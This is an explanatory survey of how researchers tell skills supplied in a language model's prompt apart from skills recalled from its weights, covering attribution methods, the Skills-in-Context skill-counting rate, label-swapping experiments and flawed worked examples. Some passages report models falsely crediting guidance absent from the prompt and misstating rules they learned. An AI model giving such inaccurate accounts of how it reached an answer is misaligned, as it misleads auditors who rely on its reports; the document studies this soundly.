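# Telling skills supplied in a prompt from skills recalled from pretraining in a language model's reasoning

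## The prompt and the weights as sources of a reasoning step

When a large language model works through a problem in writing, each step can draw on the text in its context, on what it learned in training, or on both. Source attribution is the task of deciding which. It is difficult because a step can read the same whichever source it came from.

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, adds the prediction to the text, and repeats. The text it predicts from, called the prompt or context, includes instructions, documents, worked examples, the user's question and whatever the model has written so far. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for programmers who use Claude models, likens this text to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the much larger body of data used to train the model. The weights are numbers set during training,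 and they hold whatever the model can state or do without being told. Researchers often call this parametric knowledge, which Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, defines as the knowledge that a model acquires during training and encodes in its weights.

Training usually happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large collection of text. Developers then train it further, for instance on examples of good answers or by rewarding outputs that score well. Anthropic defines fine-tuning as further training of a pretrained model on additional data, and its Claude models go through it before customers use them.

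Many current models write out a reasoning trace before the answer, as a series of steps such as sentences or numbered lines. Some steps state facts, for example that the earth is spherical. Others apply a skill, meaning a reusable procedure such as factoring a number or checking a proof. A researcher can test for a fact with one question, but can detect a skill only from what the model does across many problems. The steps that apply a skill may also share no wording with a description of it. For example, a person doing long division writes down digits, not the rules. Most experiments that set the prompt against the weights have used facts, so their results extend to skills only by inference.

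### Four possibilities for one step

A number is divisible by 11 exactly when alternately adding and subtracting its digits, starting from the right, gives a multiple of 11. A model asked whether 11 divides 7,854 might therefore write "4 − 5 + 8 − 7 = 0, so 11 divides 7,854". The step is correct (7,854 is 11 × 714), but it doesn't show whether the model took the test from the prompt or recalled it from pretraining. Determining that requires knowing what the prompt contained and what the model could do unaided.

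| Where the skill is available | What the prompt contains | What the model can do unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the prompt | The question and the digit test | Cannot produce the test |
| Only in the weights | The question alone | Applies the test |
| In either | The question and the digit test | Applies the test |
| Part in each, both needed | "A parcel code is valid if 11 divides it. Is 7854 valid?" | Applies the test, but has no rule for parcel codes |

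A skill is supplied if the prompt describes or demonstrates it, and recalled if the model can apply it from its weights without any description. The digit test can be both at once, and this overlap causes most of the difficulty in telling supplied skills from recalled ones.

Researchers can ensure that a skill comes only from the prompt by inventing it. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts containing material a model is unlikely to have seen: the legal system of a fictional country, a new programming language, altered scientific definitions, and manuals for recent products. The 1,899 tasks built on these contexts cover specialist knowledge, rule systems, procedures, and laws that the model has to work out from data. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the strongest of the ten models in the study, solved 23.7% of the tasks, but only 0.9% of a random sample of 1,000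 tasks when the contexts were removed. The tasks therefore depend on the prompt, but a model that decides a case under invented law still uses abilities the prompt didn't supply, such as reading English, weighing precedents and drawing inferences. A claim that something is "only in the prompt" therefore has to be about a specific skill, not a whole task.

The other combinations have a close parallel in research on factual knowledge. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, first asked each of six models about facts and kept only those it got right. They then wrote context that related to the stored fact in one of four ways. For the stored fact "the earth is spherical", supportive context repeated the fact. Complementary context added a missing fact, such as "Z-man was born on earth" for a question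 about the shape of Z-man's home planet. Conflicting context stated that the earth is flat, and irrelevant context stated that the earth orbits the sun.

The parcel code corresponds to complementary context, where the prompt supplies one piece of the required knowledge and the weights hold the other. Models from 2024 often handled this case badly. On questions about invented organisms, Meta's Llama 3.1-70B chose "unknown" 24% of the time with no context. When the prompt supplied only the piece it lacked, that rate rose to 63%, even though the model had the other piece in its weights and was instructed to use its own knowledge. With both pieces in the prompt, the rate fell below 1%. For OpenAI's o1, supplying the missing piece lowered the rate from 66% to 46%. A model may therefore fail to use a skill in its weights even when the task requires it, and how often this happens varies between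 models.

With supportive context, a model could reach the answer using either the prompt or its weights. Cheng and colleagues left this case out of their main results because the models behaved much the same with or without the extra text. That is sensible in a study of accuracy, but this is the hardest case for source attribution because the answer doesn't show which source the model used.

An observer also cannot assume that models generally favour one source. Cheng and colleagues found that, under a neutral instruction, few models other than o1 kept to a stored fact in more than a tenth of cases when the prompt contradicted it. Augenstein reports more mixed results from her own group's experiments. In claim verification, models often favoured the context when it conflicted with memory, but they relied more on memory in common-sense question answering, where conflicts were fewer. Manipulated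 context also swayed models more easily on facts that never change than on facts that change regularly, which is roughly the opposite of what a user would want.

### Two complications

A step becomes part of the prompt once the model has written it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, give the process in one line:

rᵢ ~ p( · | C, Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

The model draws each response token rᵢ from a probability distribution that depends on the supplied context C, the user's query Q and all earlier response tokens. Suppose the model recalls the digit test and writes it out in step one, then applies it in step four. By step four, the test is part of the model's input. Someone who examines only step four will find the test in the earlier text, even though the model originally recalled it from pretraining.

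The same mechanism can hide a real influence. To attribute a single statement, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove parts of C while holding the response so far fixed. If a user's document led the model to write out the rule in step one, deleting the document but keeping step one may leave step four unchanged. Regenerating the whole trace without the document would detect this indirect effect, but the new trace may follow different steps and contain nothing comparable to step four.

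An investigator also has to establish which earlier text was in the prompt. In a multi-turn conversation, Anthropic drops Claude's reasoning from previous turns and keeps only the visible exchange, except while Claude is partway through using a tool. A rule that Claude worked out in its reasoning two turns ago may therefore no longer be in the prompt when Claude applies it again.

A skill recalled from the weights may have been learned in pretraining, fine-tuning or some later round of training, and running the model without the skill in the prompt cannot show which. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) fine-tuned three open models on a chosen set of documents, because developers seldom publish their pretraining data and fine-tuning let the researchers control what the models had seen. The models recall this material from fine-tuning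 rather than pretraining. Tracing a skill to pretraining requires evidence about the pretraining text.

### Match, cause and capability

People discussing where a reasoning step came from tend to confuse three questions: whether the step matches a source, whether the source caused it, and whether the model could have produced it without that source.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish sources that match a model's output from sources that caused it. Corroborative attribution compares the content of an output with the content of a source. A source can corroborate an output by containing the same words, paraphrasing it, or logically implying it. The comparison does not depend on how the output was produced, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if a different model wrote it. For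 example, a page that explains the digit test corroborates the step about 7,854 even if the page was never in the model's prompt.

The formal definition of contributive attribution scores a training document s by how the output would differ if the model had been trained on everything except s. Worledge and colleagues offer two ways to measure the difference. One is the change in the model's loss, which measures how improbable the original output is under the model. The other compares the meanings of the two outputs. For example, a model might give the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If the model trained without s gives "at least 3,000 kilometers", then s contributed, because the new answer doesn't imply the original one. If it gives 3,475,000 meters, s did not contribute by this second measure, because the two answers agree, but the loss could still change a lot.

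That definition covers only training documents. In an appendix, Worledge and colleagues suggest an equivalent for text in the prompt, which asks what the model would output if the passage were absent. ContextCite adopts this version and gives the example of a model that makes a false statement because it misread a passage. A search for support finds nothing, since no passage supports the statement, but a causal test should identify the misread passage. A source can also match the model's output without causing it, as when the digit test is on page forty of a manual but the model works from memory.

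There is less research on the weights as a source than on the prompt. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of methods for generating text with evidence, found only 25 papers on attribution to what a model has stored. Of these, 72% evaluated how existing models attribute their output, without changing the models or their training data.

Capability is a separate question from the other two. If an output changes after a researcher removes a supplied skill, the experiment has shown reliance on that part of the prompt. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a documentation passage which correctly states that a certain command works in the older, 1.x versions of pandas, a Python library. A model that already has this information answers the same way with or without the passage, because removing the text leaves the learned knowledge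 in place. A method based on removal therefore gives the passage a low score, just as it would a passage about something else. Trinh and colleagues accordingly distinguish the contribution of a passage's text from that of the knowledge it carries. They also distinguish a passage that is necessary for a correct answer, so that removing it leads to an error, from one that is sufficient, so that a model given little else still answers correctly. In the example of 7,854, a written digit test can be sufficient without being necessary. An unchanged output also doesn't show whether both sources produced the answer (overdetermination) or only one did while the other was available as a backup (preemption).

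A common way to resolve the ambiguity is to make the two sources disagree and see which one the model follows. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that this confuses where an answer came from with how the model settles a conflict. The objection is sound. Suppose the prompt gives a false test for divisibility by 11, in which the digits are simply added. If they add up to 24, which 11 does not divide, a model that answers "no" has evidently followed the prompt. But the same model may not use the prompt when the test there is correct and agrees with what the model has stored. Brink, Boer and Ulmer instead build pairs of examples in which only one source is available at a time. This gives clean labels but leaves out the cases where both sources are present.

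### What auditors need to know

Many software agents, which are models that act through tools, load skill files. These are short documents that describe a procedure and are added to the prompt when a task calls for it. An operator who wants to stop a behaviour may delete the file, but whether that works depends on whether the model can carry out the procedure without it. If the weights also encode the procedure, the behaviour can survive the deletion. An auditor can't tell whether it will from a close match between the agent's steps and the file.

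A model may also cite a procedure, for example by writing that it followed the hospital's dosing protocol. This is a claimed use, a statement by the model that it applied a skill. A reader can compare the protocol with the answer to check whether it corroborates every line. Even if it does, an auditor also needs a causal test before treating the citation as evidence of how the model reached the answer. Worledge and colleagues ask for the same combination in audits of memorisation, where an output must exactly match a training document and that document must have strongly influenced it.

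The best remedy for a hazardous ability depends on whether it came from the prompt or the weights. If a model helps a user attack a computer system after the user has pasted in technical documents, the ability may have come from the documents, from the weights, or from both together when neither would have been enough alone. Filtering what users can submit does little about a skill that the model can apply unaided. If any user can paste a skill back in, removing it from the weights does little either.

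## Skills-in-Context prompting: counting the skills a model names

In *Skills-in-Context*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to sort reasoning steps by source. They had language models name a skill at each step of a solution, then counted how many of the named skills were absent from the prompt. They concluded that the absent ones came from pretraining. This was a side question, as their main aim was to get models to combine simple skills to solve problems harder than the examples in the prompt.

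### The prompt and the triangle problem

A Skills-in-Context prompt begins with a list of skills, each with a name and a description or small example. It then gives worked examples whose steps refer to the skills by name, and ends with the problem to solve. In one task, the model must join the last letters of several words. One listed skill puts the words into a list, and another returns the last letter of a word. A worked example applies both to "apple, banana" to get "ea". The worked examples had at most two words, but ChatGPT solved every test problem with twelve words.

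Chen and colleagues could write out every skill by hand for a task like that, but MATH, a benchmark of competition problems in seven school subjects, requires too many. They therefore asked the model to list "basic skills" in each subject and describe each one, and wrote seven worked examples themselves, one per subject. They open the list by telling the model that it knows many skills and that these are only some of them. In one worked example, they cite Pascal's Triangle, which isn't on the list. They thus invite the model to name skills of its own and give it an example of doing so.

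In one MATH problem, triangle ABC has sides AB = 13, BC = 14 and AC = 15, and the line that bisects the angle at A meets BC at D. The model has to find the area of triangle ADC. The main steps are:

1. By the Angle Bisector Theorem, D divides BC in the ratio of the other two sides, 13 : 15, so DC = 14 × 15/28 = 7.5.
2. Heron's Formula gives the area of the whole triangle from its sides. Half the perimeter is 21, so the area is √(21 × 8 × 7 × 6) = 84.
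3. Under the label Area, the model scales this down to triangle ADC: 84 × 7.5/14 = 45.

The prompt's skill list includes Area. The Angle Bisector Theorem and Heron's Formula are not in the list or in any worked example, so Chen and colleagues classify them as "internal" skills, meaning they come from the model's pretrained knowledge.

### The internal skill activation rate

The internal skill activation rate is the average share of internal skills among the skills that a model uses in each question. For a single question, this amounts to:

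rate = (skills named in the solution but absent from the prompt) ÷ (all skills named in the solution)

For example, one problem is to count the numbers in the list 2008, 2003, 1998, …, 8, 3. GPT-4's solution cites Arithmetic Sequence, which is not in the prompt, and then Solve Equation, Sub, Div and Add, which are. One of the five skills is internal, a rate of 20%. But the solution cites Solve Equation three times, so counting every citation would give one in seven, or 14%. The published definition doesn't specify whether to count repeated citations.

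On MATH as a whole, the rate was 24.3% for GPT-4 and 14.9% for ChatGPT, with large differences between subjects.

| Subject | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Unlisted skills that GPT-4 often named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-algebra | 6.5% | 12.7% | Pythagorean Theorem, Rounding |
| Algebra | 5.7% | 16.0% | Absolute Value, Slope |
| Intermediate algebra | 13.2% | 33.4% | Substitution, Completing the Square |
| Geometry | 19.0% | 37.0% | Pythagorean Theorem, Trigonometry |
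| Probability | 9.1% | 4.4% | Binomial Theorem, Expected Value |
| Number theory | 7.8% | 12.1% | Divisors, Divisibility Rules |
| Pre-calculus | 45.2% | 65.5% | Trigonometric Identities, Dot Product |
| All subjects | 14.9% | 24.3% | |

Much of this variation probably comes from which skills the list includes. It covers probability well, with entries for factorials, permutations, combinations, conditional probability and the rules for adding and multiplying probabilities, but it omits standard pre-calculus topics such as trigonometric identities, dot products and matrix multiplication. Adding a dozen such entries would lower the pre-calculus rate without changing what GPT-4 knows. If the list were empty and the worked examples named no skills, the rate would be 100% for any model.

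The same problem affects the comparison between the two models. Each model used skills it had written itself, so the gap between 24.3% and 14.9% may be due to differences in the skill lists as much as differences between the models.

Chen and colleagues held the model fixed in one comparison, giving ChatGPT the skills written by GPT-4 in place of its own. ChatGPT's accuracy on MATH was 38.9% with GPT-4's skills and 40.6% with its own, and its internal rate rose from 12.5% with GPT-4's skills to 14.9% with its own. They infer that a model connects more easily with its stored skills when it wrote the list, and that activating more internal skills improves performance. The results by subject give this some support, because accuracy and internal rate moved in the same direction in all seven subjects. ChatGPT did better with GPT-4's list only in algebra, where its internal rate was also higher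 with that list.

Swapping the list changes both the help the model receives and the set of names that count as internal, so the experiment can't show that internal skills caused the extra correct answers. A high internal-skill rate also doesn't go with high accuracy across subjects. GPT-4 solved 79.7% of pre-algebra problems, where its rate was 12.7%, and 36.6% of pre-calculus problems, where its rate was 65.5%. Chen and colleagues say their prompt makes models draw on internal skills more actively, but they report no rate for ordinary prompts. A model could use Heron's formula just as often under an ordinary prompt without labelling it.

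### Listed skills may also be recalled

The rate treats a listed skill as taken from the prompt. But a language model wrote the MATH list, and in the main results the same model was then tested. GPT-4 had already produced the name and description of Factoring from its weights, given little more than the name of a subject. Describing a skill is easier than applying it, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4 could factor without help, but many of the listed skills were probably available from both the prompt and pretraining.

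In every subject, Add, one of the simplest skills, is among the ten listed skills that GPT-4 named most often. In a separate test, ChatGPT got every sum of two-, three- and four-digit numbers right with no skill list and no examples. A model that can do this doesn't need the prompt's entry for Add, which gives one sum as an illustration, but each use of Add still counts toward the rate as a skill from the prompt.

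GPT-4 had also been trained on this kind of problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company included data from the MATH training set in GPT-4's training but held some of it back.

A skill's name can be a poor guide to the description supplied with it. In the published list, the entry for Complex Number opens with the description of the quadratic formula, apparently because of a copying error. Complex Number was still among the ten listed skills that GPT-4 cited most often in intermediate algebra and pre-calculus. If the prompt contained the same error, GPT-4 took the name from the prompt and the mathematics from its weights. However, the paper abbreviates the entry, so the rest of the description may have been correct.

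The last step of the triangle problem raises a similar doubt. The printed part of the entry for Area defines area as the space a shape covers, but the step needs the fact that triangles of equal height have areas proportional to their bases. The prompt may have supplied only the label Area, though a reader who sees that label might attribute the whole step to the prompt.

Later methods have the same overlap by design. In *Metacognitive Reuse* (2025), a model reviews its own reasoning traces, extracts steps it repeatedly derives, and turns them into short named procedures. In one setting, the model then receives these procedures in its prompt. They can shorten its reasoning, but the model could already produce the steps without them.

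### Unlisted names are better evidence, with exceptions

A skill the model names can be more informative when the prompt doesn't list it. Nothing in the prompt gives Heron's formula, so a model that states and applies it correctly must have recalled it or derived it from other knowledge. When a skill is this specific, its absence from the prompt is good evidence that it came from the model's weights.

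Other names are too imprecise to support that inference. In number theory, the unlisted skills that GPT-4 often names include Exponents and Modular Arithmetic, but the prompt lists Exp, Mod and Congruences. Counting by name classes Exponents and Modular Arithmetic as recalled, even though the prompt describes much the same mathematics.

Whether two names refer to one skill also depends on how finely someone divides the subject. In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to name the skill behind each of 7,500 MATH training problems. It produced about 5,000 names, which it then merged into 117. The label for one problem about the circle inscribed in a triangle changed from "understanding of triangle properties and circle radius calculation" to "understanding of triangles". Almost no list of skills would include the first name, though many would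 match the second. Merging also left some duplicates. GPT-4's final list of 20-odd skills for a set of grade-school problems included both "multiplication and addition" and "addition and multiplication".

These names still have practical value. When Didolkar and colleagues chose worked examples by matching skill names, GPT-4 solved 53.9% of MATH problems, against 50.3% when they matched by broad topic. The names evidently carry information about what a problem requires, but this result doesn't show where the model gets the skill.

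In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o solve test questions and name the skill at each step. They used the names to describe the questions, not to analyse GPT-4o. Three other models judged 94.1% of the sampled skills relevant to their questions, and the proportion was about the same when GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. A model can therefore name relevant skills for a problem and still fail to solve it.

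Chen and colleagues found something similar in samples of ChatGPT's errors. The most common cause across their tasks was a basic skill missing from the prompt, particularly one the model hadn't mastered in training either. So when the model names a skill that isn't in the prompt, this is evidence that it recalled the skill only if it also applies the skill correctly.

The rate also depends on how thoroughly the model labels its work. To find the midpoint of two points, GPT-4 cited the Midpoint Formula, Add and Div, so one skill in three was internal. To find the average of 2, 4, 6 and 8, it also added and divided but cited only Average, so the rate was 100%.

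### How much the descriptions contributed

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered, though on a different task. The model has to find the highest sum it can make from a sequence of numbers without using two adjacent numbers. For 3, 2, 1, 5, the answer is 3 + 5 = 8. The prompt describes three skills: finding the length of a list, finding its largest number, and adding two numbers.

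| Prompt | Accuracy on sequences of eight numbers |
|---|---|
| Full Skills-in-Context prompt | 98% |
| Skill descriptions removed | 94% |
| Skill names removed from the worked steps | 82% |
| Ordinary worked examples (chain-of-thought) | 72% |

The paper attributes these results to ChatGPT, but the top and bottom figures match its main results for GPT-4. ChatGPT scored 92% and 55.5% in those main results, so the label may be a mistake.

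Removing the skill descriptions lowered the score by only 4 points, while removing the skill names from the worked steps lowered it by 16. The small drop without descriptions is unsurprising for skills as basic as adding two numbers, and it fits the view that the model already had them. But the worked examples still demonstrated each skill, so the prompt was still supplying the skills. The test therefore shows that the descriptions added little to the examples, but it does not show whether the model needed either to carry out the individual skills.

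The larger effect of the names suggests that they help the model organise its solution. Chen and colleagues found a related benefit when they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2-70B on GPT-4's labelled solutions to grade-school problems. The model then solved 18.5% of MATH problems from a standard prompt with no worked examples, compared with 14.1% after fine-tuning on ordinary step-by-step solutions. Labels can thus improve a model's reasoning even without a list of skills to refer to.

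The Skills-in-Context paper reports no run on MATH with the skill descriptions removed. In the nearest comparison, ChatGPT solved 40.6% of MATH with the prompt written for it and 31.3% with a prompt written for the grade-school problems. The two prompts differ in both their skills and their worked examples, so the gap of about 9 points can't be attributed to the descriptions.

The evidence that the prompt as a whole can supply a procedure is clearer. ChatGPT got 0% of five-digit multiplications right without examples, 2% with ordinary worked examples, and 48.5% with the Skills-in-Context prompt, which explains how to split the numbers into digits and add the partial products. This improvement, found by comparing accuracy between runs rather than by counting the skills the model names, shows that the model relied on the prompt.

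### Crediting a prompt that is no longer there

A model can also attribute a skill to the prompt when the skill now comes from its weights. In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to train agents to follow procedures without loading them each time. They gave two Qwen models a written skill and had them attempt household tasks, online shopping and grid puzzles. They then fine-tuned each model on its own successful runs, with the skill text removed from the prompt.

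Models fine-tuned with the skill text removed still learned the procedures. When neither group had the text at test time, they completed more tasks than models fine-tuned with the text left in. But they referred to guidance that wasn't in the prompt in 12.2% to 46.0% of test runs, compared with at most 2.2% for models fine-tuned with the text left in. Along with the procedures, they had learned to reproduce phrases from the training runs such as "According to the task guidance".

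Liu and colleagues then stopped training the models on the sentences that referred to the missing text. False references fell by 72.5% to 94.6%, while success at the tasks held steady. Training can therefore change what a model writes about the source of a skill while leaving the skill intact. Similarly, a model may write a phrase like "Using the Skill Factoring" in a Skills-in-Context solution because the worked examples contain it, regardless of where its factoring skill comes from.

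### What the rate measures

The internal skill activation rate is the share of skill names in a model's solutions that are not on a particular list. If researchers merged synonyms and excluded skills that the model misapplied, the rate would also be a minimum for the share of named skills that the model can recall. It would not be a maximum, because the model may also be able to recall the listed skills.

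When a model names a specific skill that the prompt doesn't list and applies it correctly, an auditor can conclude that the knowledge is in the weights. Naming a listed skill doesn't show whether the model drew on the prompt or on pretraining. To find out whether it relied on the listed text, the auditor has to run the model without that text, as *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) does to test whether models use the skills they claim to use.

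The MATH results are now out of date. GPT-4 solved 56.4% of the benchmark with Skills-in-Context prompting. In January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for a 500-problem sample, with 96.4%. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because the scores have saturated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on it.

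Vals AI's prompt contains one short worked example and no list of skills. A model that scores 96% with this prompt has in its weights nearly all the skills that MATH requires. If someone repeated the count with such a model, almost every listed skill it named would be one it could also recall, and the rate would depend mainly on which skills the researchers listed.

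## Altered examples: does a prompt teach a skill or call it up?

In the Skills-in-Context experiments, removing the skill names from the worked steps hurt accuracy more than removing the skill descriptions did. A name such as "Factoring" contains no instructions for factoring, so the names may have helped by indicating which stored skill to use. This case doesn't fit a simple split between prompt and weights, because the prompt affects a step without containing the procedure.

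Researchers have studied it mainly through in-context learning, in which a model performs a task after reading a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two ways the examples can help. In task recognition, the model identifies a task it already knows and applies what it learned in pretraining. In task learning, it acquires a new mapping from inputs to labels by studying which label goes with which input. If only task recognition is at work, then:

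p(y | x, input–label pairs) = p(y | x, inputs, labels)

Here x is the new input and y is the model's answer. On the right-hand side, the inputs and labels are two separate collections, so swapping labels between examples makes no difference, whereas task learning depends on which label goes with which input.

### One review under four conditions

Suppose a prompt contains two labelled film reviews, "Dull from start to finish" and "A warm, funny film", and then asks for the label of a third, "I laughed all the way home". An experimenter can change the labels without changing the reviews.

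| Condition | Label for "Dull…" | Label for "A warm…" | What success over many such prompts rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | negative | positive | Neither task recognition nor task learning |
| Random | drawn by lot | drawn by lot | That the model needed correct pairs |
| Abstract | 0 | 1 | That the model relied only on the meaning of the label words |
| Reversed | positive | negative | That the model kept to the usual meaning of the label words |

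In the reversed condition, the correct answer for the cheerful new review is "negative"; in the other conditions, it is the usual answer or its code. A single answer is uninformative because a model guessing between two labels would be right half the time.

### Random and abstract labels

The best-known random-label experiment used models that are now old, such as GPT-3, from 2020. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters (learned weights) and scored each model's answers in two ways. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but tested the two largest models on only six of them. Each prompt normally had 16 examples.

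Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points in nearly all the set-ups. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even labels that were always wrong could help. With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they preserved 97% of the benefit of correct examples in multiple choice, but in classification they lowered the model's performance by nearly 10 points.

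Prompts with random labels still generally beat prompts with no examples. To find out what the examples contributed, Min and colleagues replaced other parts of them. Swapping the example texts for unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they compared. Swapping the labels for random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict a label from a text. Prompts with only texts or only labels, without the paired format, did about as badly as prompts with no examples, or worse. So the examples specified the kind of text, the permitted answers and the layout, and the model supplied the link between a review and its sentiment.

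This is good evidence that the weights were often sufficient. It doesn't show that a model ignores correct pairs when it has them. The preemption problem applies here too, since a model may fall back on its own version of a skill when the prompt's version is corrupted. Some effects were also much larger than the averages, including a drop of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a set of financial sentences.

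Pan and colleagues added the abstract condition, in which they removed all wording that described the task and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols. They reassigned these labels for each prompt because the models had learned in pretraining to associate even "0" with "negative". They also compared more model sizes, testing GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA and OPT models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets.

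With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew or were given more examples. The smallest GPT-3 model was about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With abstract labels, small models did poorly however many examples they had, but large ones improved steeply with more. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct natural ones. Pan and colleagues conclude that task recognition is available at every size, while task learning appears only in larger models. This also explains much of Min and colleagues' earlier result, since most of their experiments used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found evidence that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition went with worse in-context learning.

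Later evidence weakens the case for the size threshold. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, repeated the random-label experiment on seven newer models of about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Contrary to Min and colleagues' findings, accuracy on tasks such as sentiment and hate-speech classification depended heavily on how many of the example labels were correct. When most labels were wrong, adding examples made the models perform worse.

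### How much does task learning teach?

A model that succeeds with 0 and 1 as labels has learned something from the prompt, but perhaps very little. It must work out that 1 marks the pleasant reviews, but its ability to judge sentiment probably comes from pretraining, because that would be a lot to learn from 16 examples. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might map the examples back to concepts it already has, which would make task learning an advanced form of task recognition.

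Reversed labels conflict more directly with stored knowledge, because the label words mean the opposite of what they usually mean. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that a few examples can't override the meanings of label words at this scale. On film reviews, Llama 3.1-8B was 90.4% accurate with no examples, 92.5% with eight correctly labeled examples and 47.4% with eight whose labels were reversed.

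These figures support a milder conclusion, that the reversed examples changed many of the model's answers but didn't make it adopt either rule. With no examples, it would have matched the reversed labels about 10% of the time. With eight reversed examples, it matched them 52.6% of the time, which is near chance. Wang, Tse and Zhu also reversed labels, used up to 32 examples, and report that all their models learned the new associations. They measured improvement over a prompt with no examples, and by that standard Krishna Kumar's model improved too.

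In the correct-label run, the two sources overlapped in 86.4% of cases, meaning that Llama's answer was right and was also the answer it gave with no examples.

A cleaner test uses tasks that no model can have stored. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) asked models to predict the outputs of randomly generated linear formulas, each a weighted sum of several inputs plus noise. The prompt could describe the formula by giving approximate weights, their precision, and the probability that they belonged to the right task. They measure a description's value as the number of examples that would reduce the error by the same amount. For an ideal predictor with five inputs and no examples yet, a very precise and fully reliable description is worth about 106 examples. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it describes a different task, it is worth about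 4.7 examples.

Without reasoning, all the language models made far less use of very precise descriptions than the ideal predictor did. With reasoning, most came close to it. A current model can therefore take the specific content of a task from its prompt, and writing out steps helps it. The general abilities it needs, here arithmetic, still come from training, as they did with the invented laws in CL-bench.

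A model can also learn to perform a new task without being able to describe it correctly. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, gave four models of 24 to 72 billion parameters 100 or 200 labelled examples of an invented rule, such as one requiring one attribute to be high and another to be low. They checked that the examples left only one possible rule. The models often predicted new labels accurately but stated the rule wrongly, typically by including attributes that didn't matter. A model may label each new case by comparing it with similar examples. An auditor who asks a model what it learned from its prompt can therefore get a wrong account of a task that the model performs well.

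### Worked examples with errors in them

Worked examples show a procedure rather than a one-word label. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the question to reasoning, using models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. In one test, the models received grade-school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K benchmark after worked examples about sport, dates or coin flips. The models still did arithmetic. Some of these mismatched prompts worked nearly as well as matching ones, and clearly better than a prompt that only asked the model to think step by step.

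The sport examples can't have taught the models arithmetic, so the models already had that skill. The examples instead changed how the models wrote. Like the examples, the models' solutions used more connecting words, such as "so" and "then", and fewer verbs.

In a second test, Yang and colleagues put errors into matching examples and increased the number of examples to 40. They changed only the final answer in one version and only the reasoning in the other. For arithmetic, they swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division, so a step like "3 + 4 = 7" would become "3 − 4 = 7".

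| Task | 4 or 5 faulty examples | 40 with wrong answers | 40 with wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K arithmetic | Little effect | Accuracy falls by nearly half | Accuracy halves |
| Working out dates | Little effect | Accuracy falls by nearly half | Accuracy halves |
| Coin flips (heads up or not) | Little effect | Sharpest fall, as answers reverse | Fairly stable |

Yang and colleagues interpret this as the model relying less on pretrained knowledge and more on the prompt as examples accumulate. The coin-flip result best supports this interpretation. The task has only two answers, the faulty examples consistently reverse them, and even an 8-billion-parameter model began giving reversed answers. It had picked up a mapping that contradicted both its training and the reasoning in the examples.

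The arithmetic result is harder to interpret. Random final answers contain no rule to learn, so the loss of accuracy there must be some kind of disruption. The exchanged signs do follow a rule, so the model might have learned to subtract where it should add, or it might just have become less reliable. Yang and colleagues found that the probabilities of the model's chosen tokens fluctuated more after faulty examples, which suggests disruption but doesn't rule out that the model learned the altered rule. To tell the two apart, one would need to check whether the wrong answers are the ones the altered procedure would produce. BackroomBench, discussed in a later section, applies this kind of test to skills with swapped contents.

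The lack of effect at four or five examples was found on familiar tasks with ample training data, so it doesn't mean that models generally ignore short prompts. In 2022, *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* reported an extreme case in which none of the alterations to the examples had much effect on Flan-PaLM, a Google model that had been trained directly on such reasoning tasks. The paper recommends testing on tasks where models have less prior knowledge. If errors in a supplied procedure don't affect a model's performance, an auditor has evidence that the model can do without that procedure, at least on the problems in the test.

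### Heads that copy and heads that signal a task

Some researchers have looked inside the model for both uses of a prompt, teaching a skill and calling one up. Most large language models are transformers, which contain many small components called attention heads. Each head gathers information from earlier tokens and passes it to later stages of the computation.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue a pattern. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the prompt, an induction head responds to the next A by making B more likely:

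[A][B] … [A] → [B]

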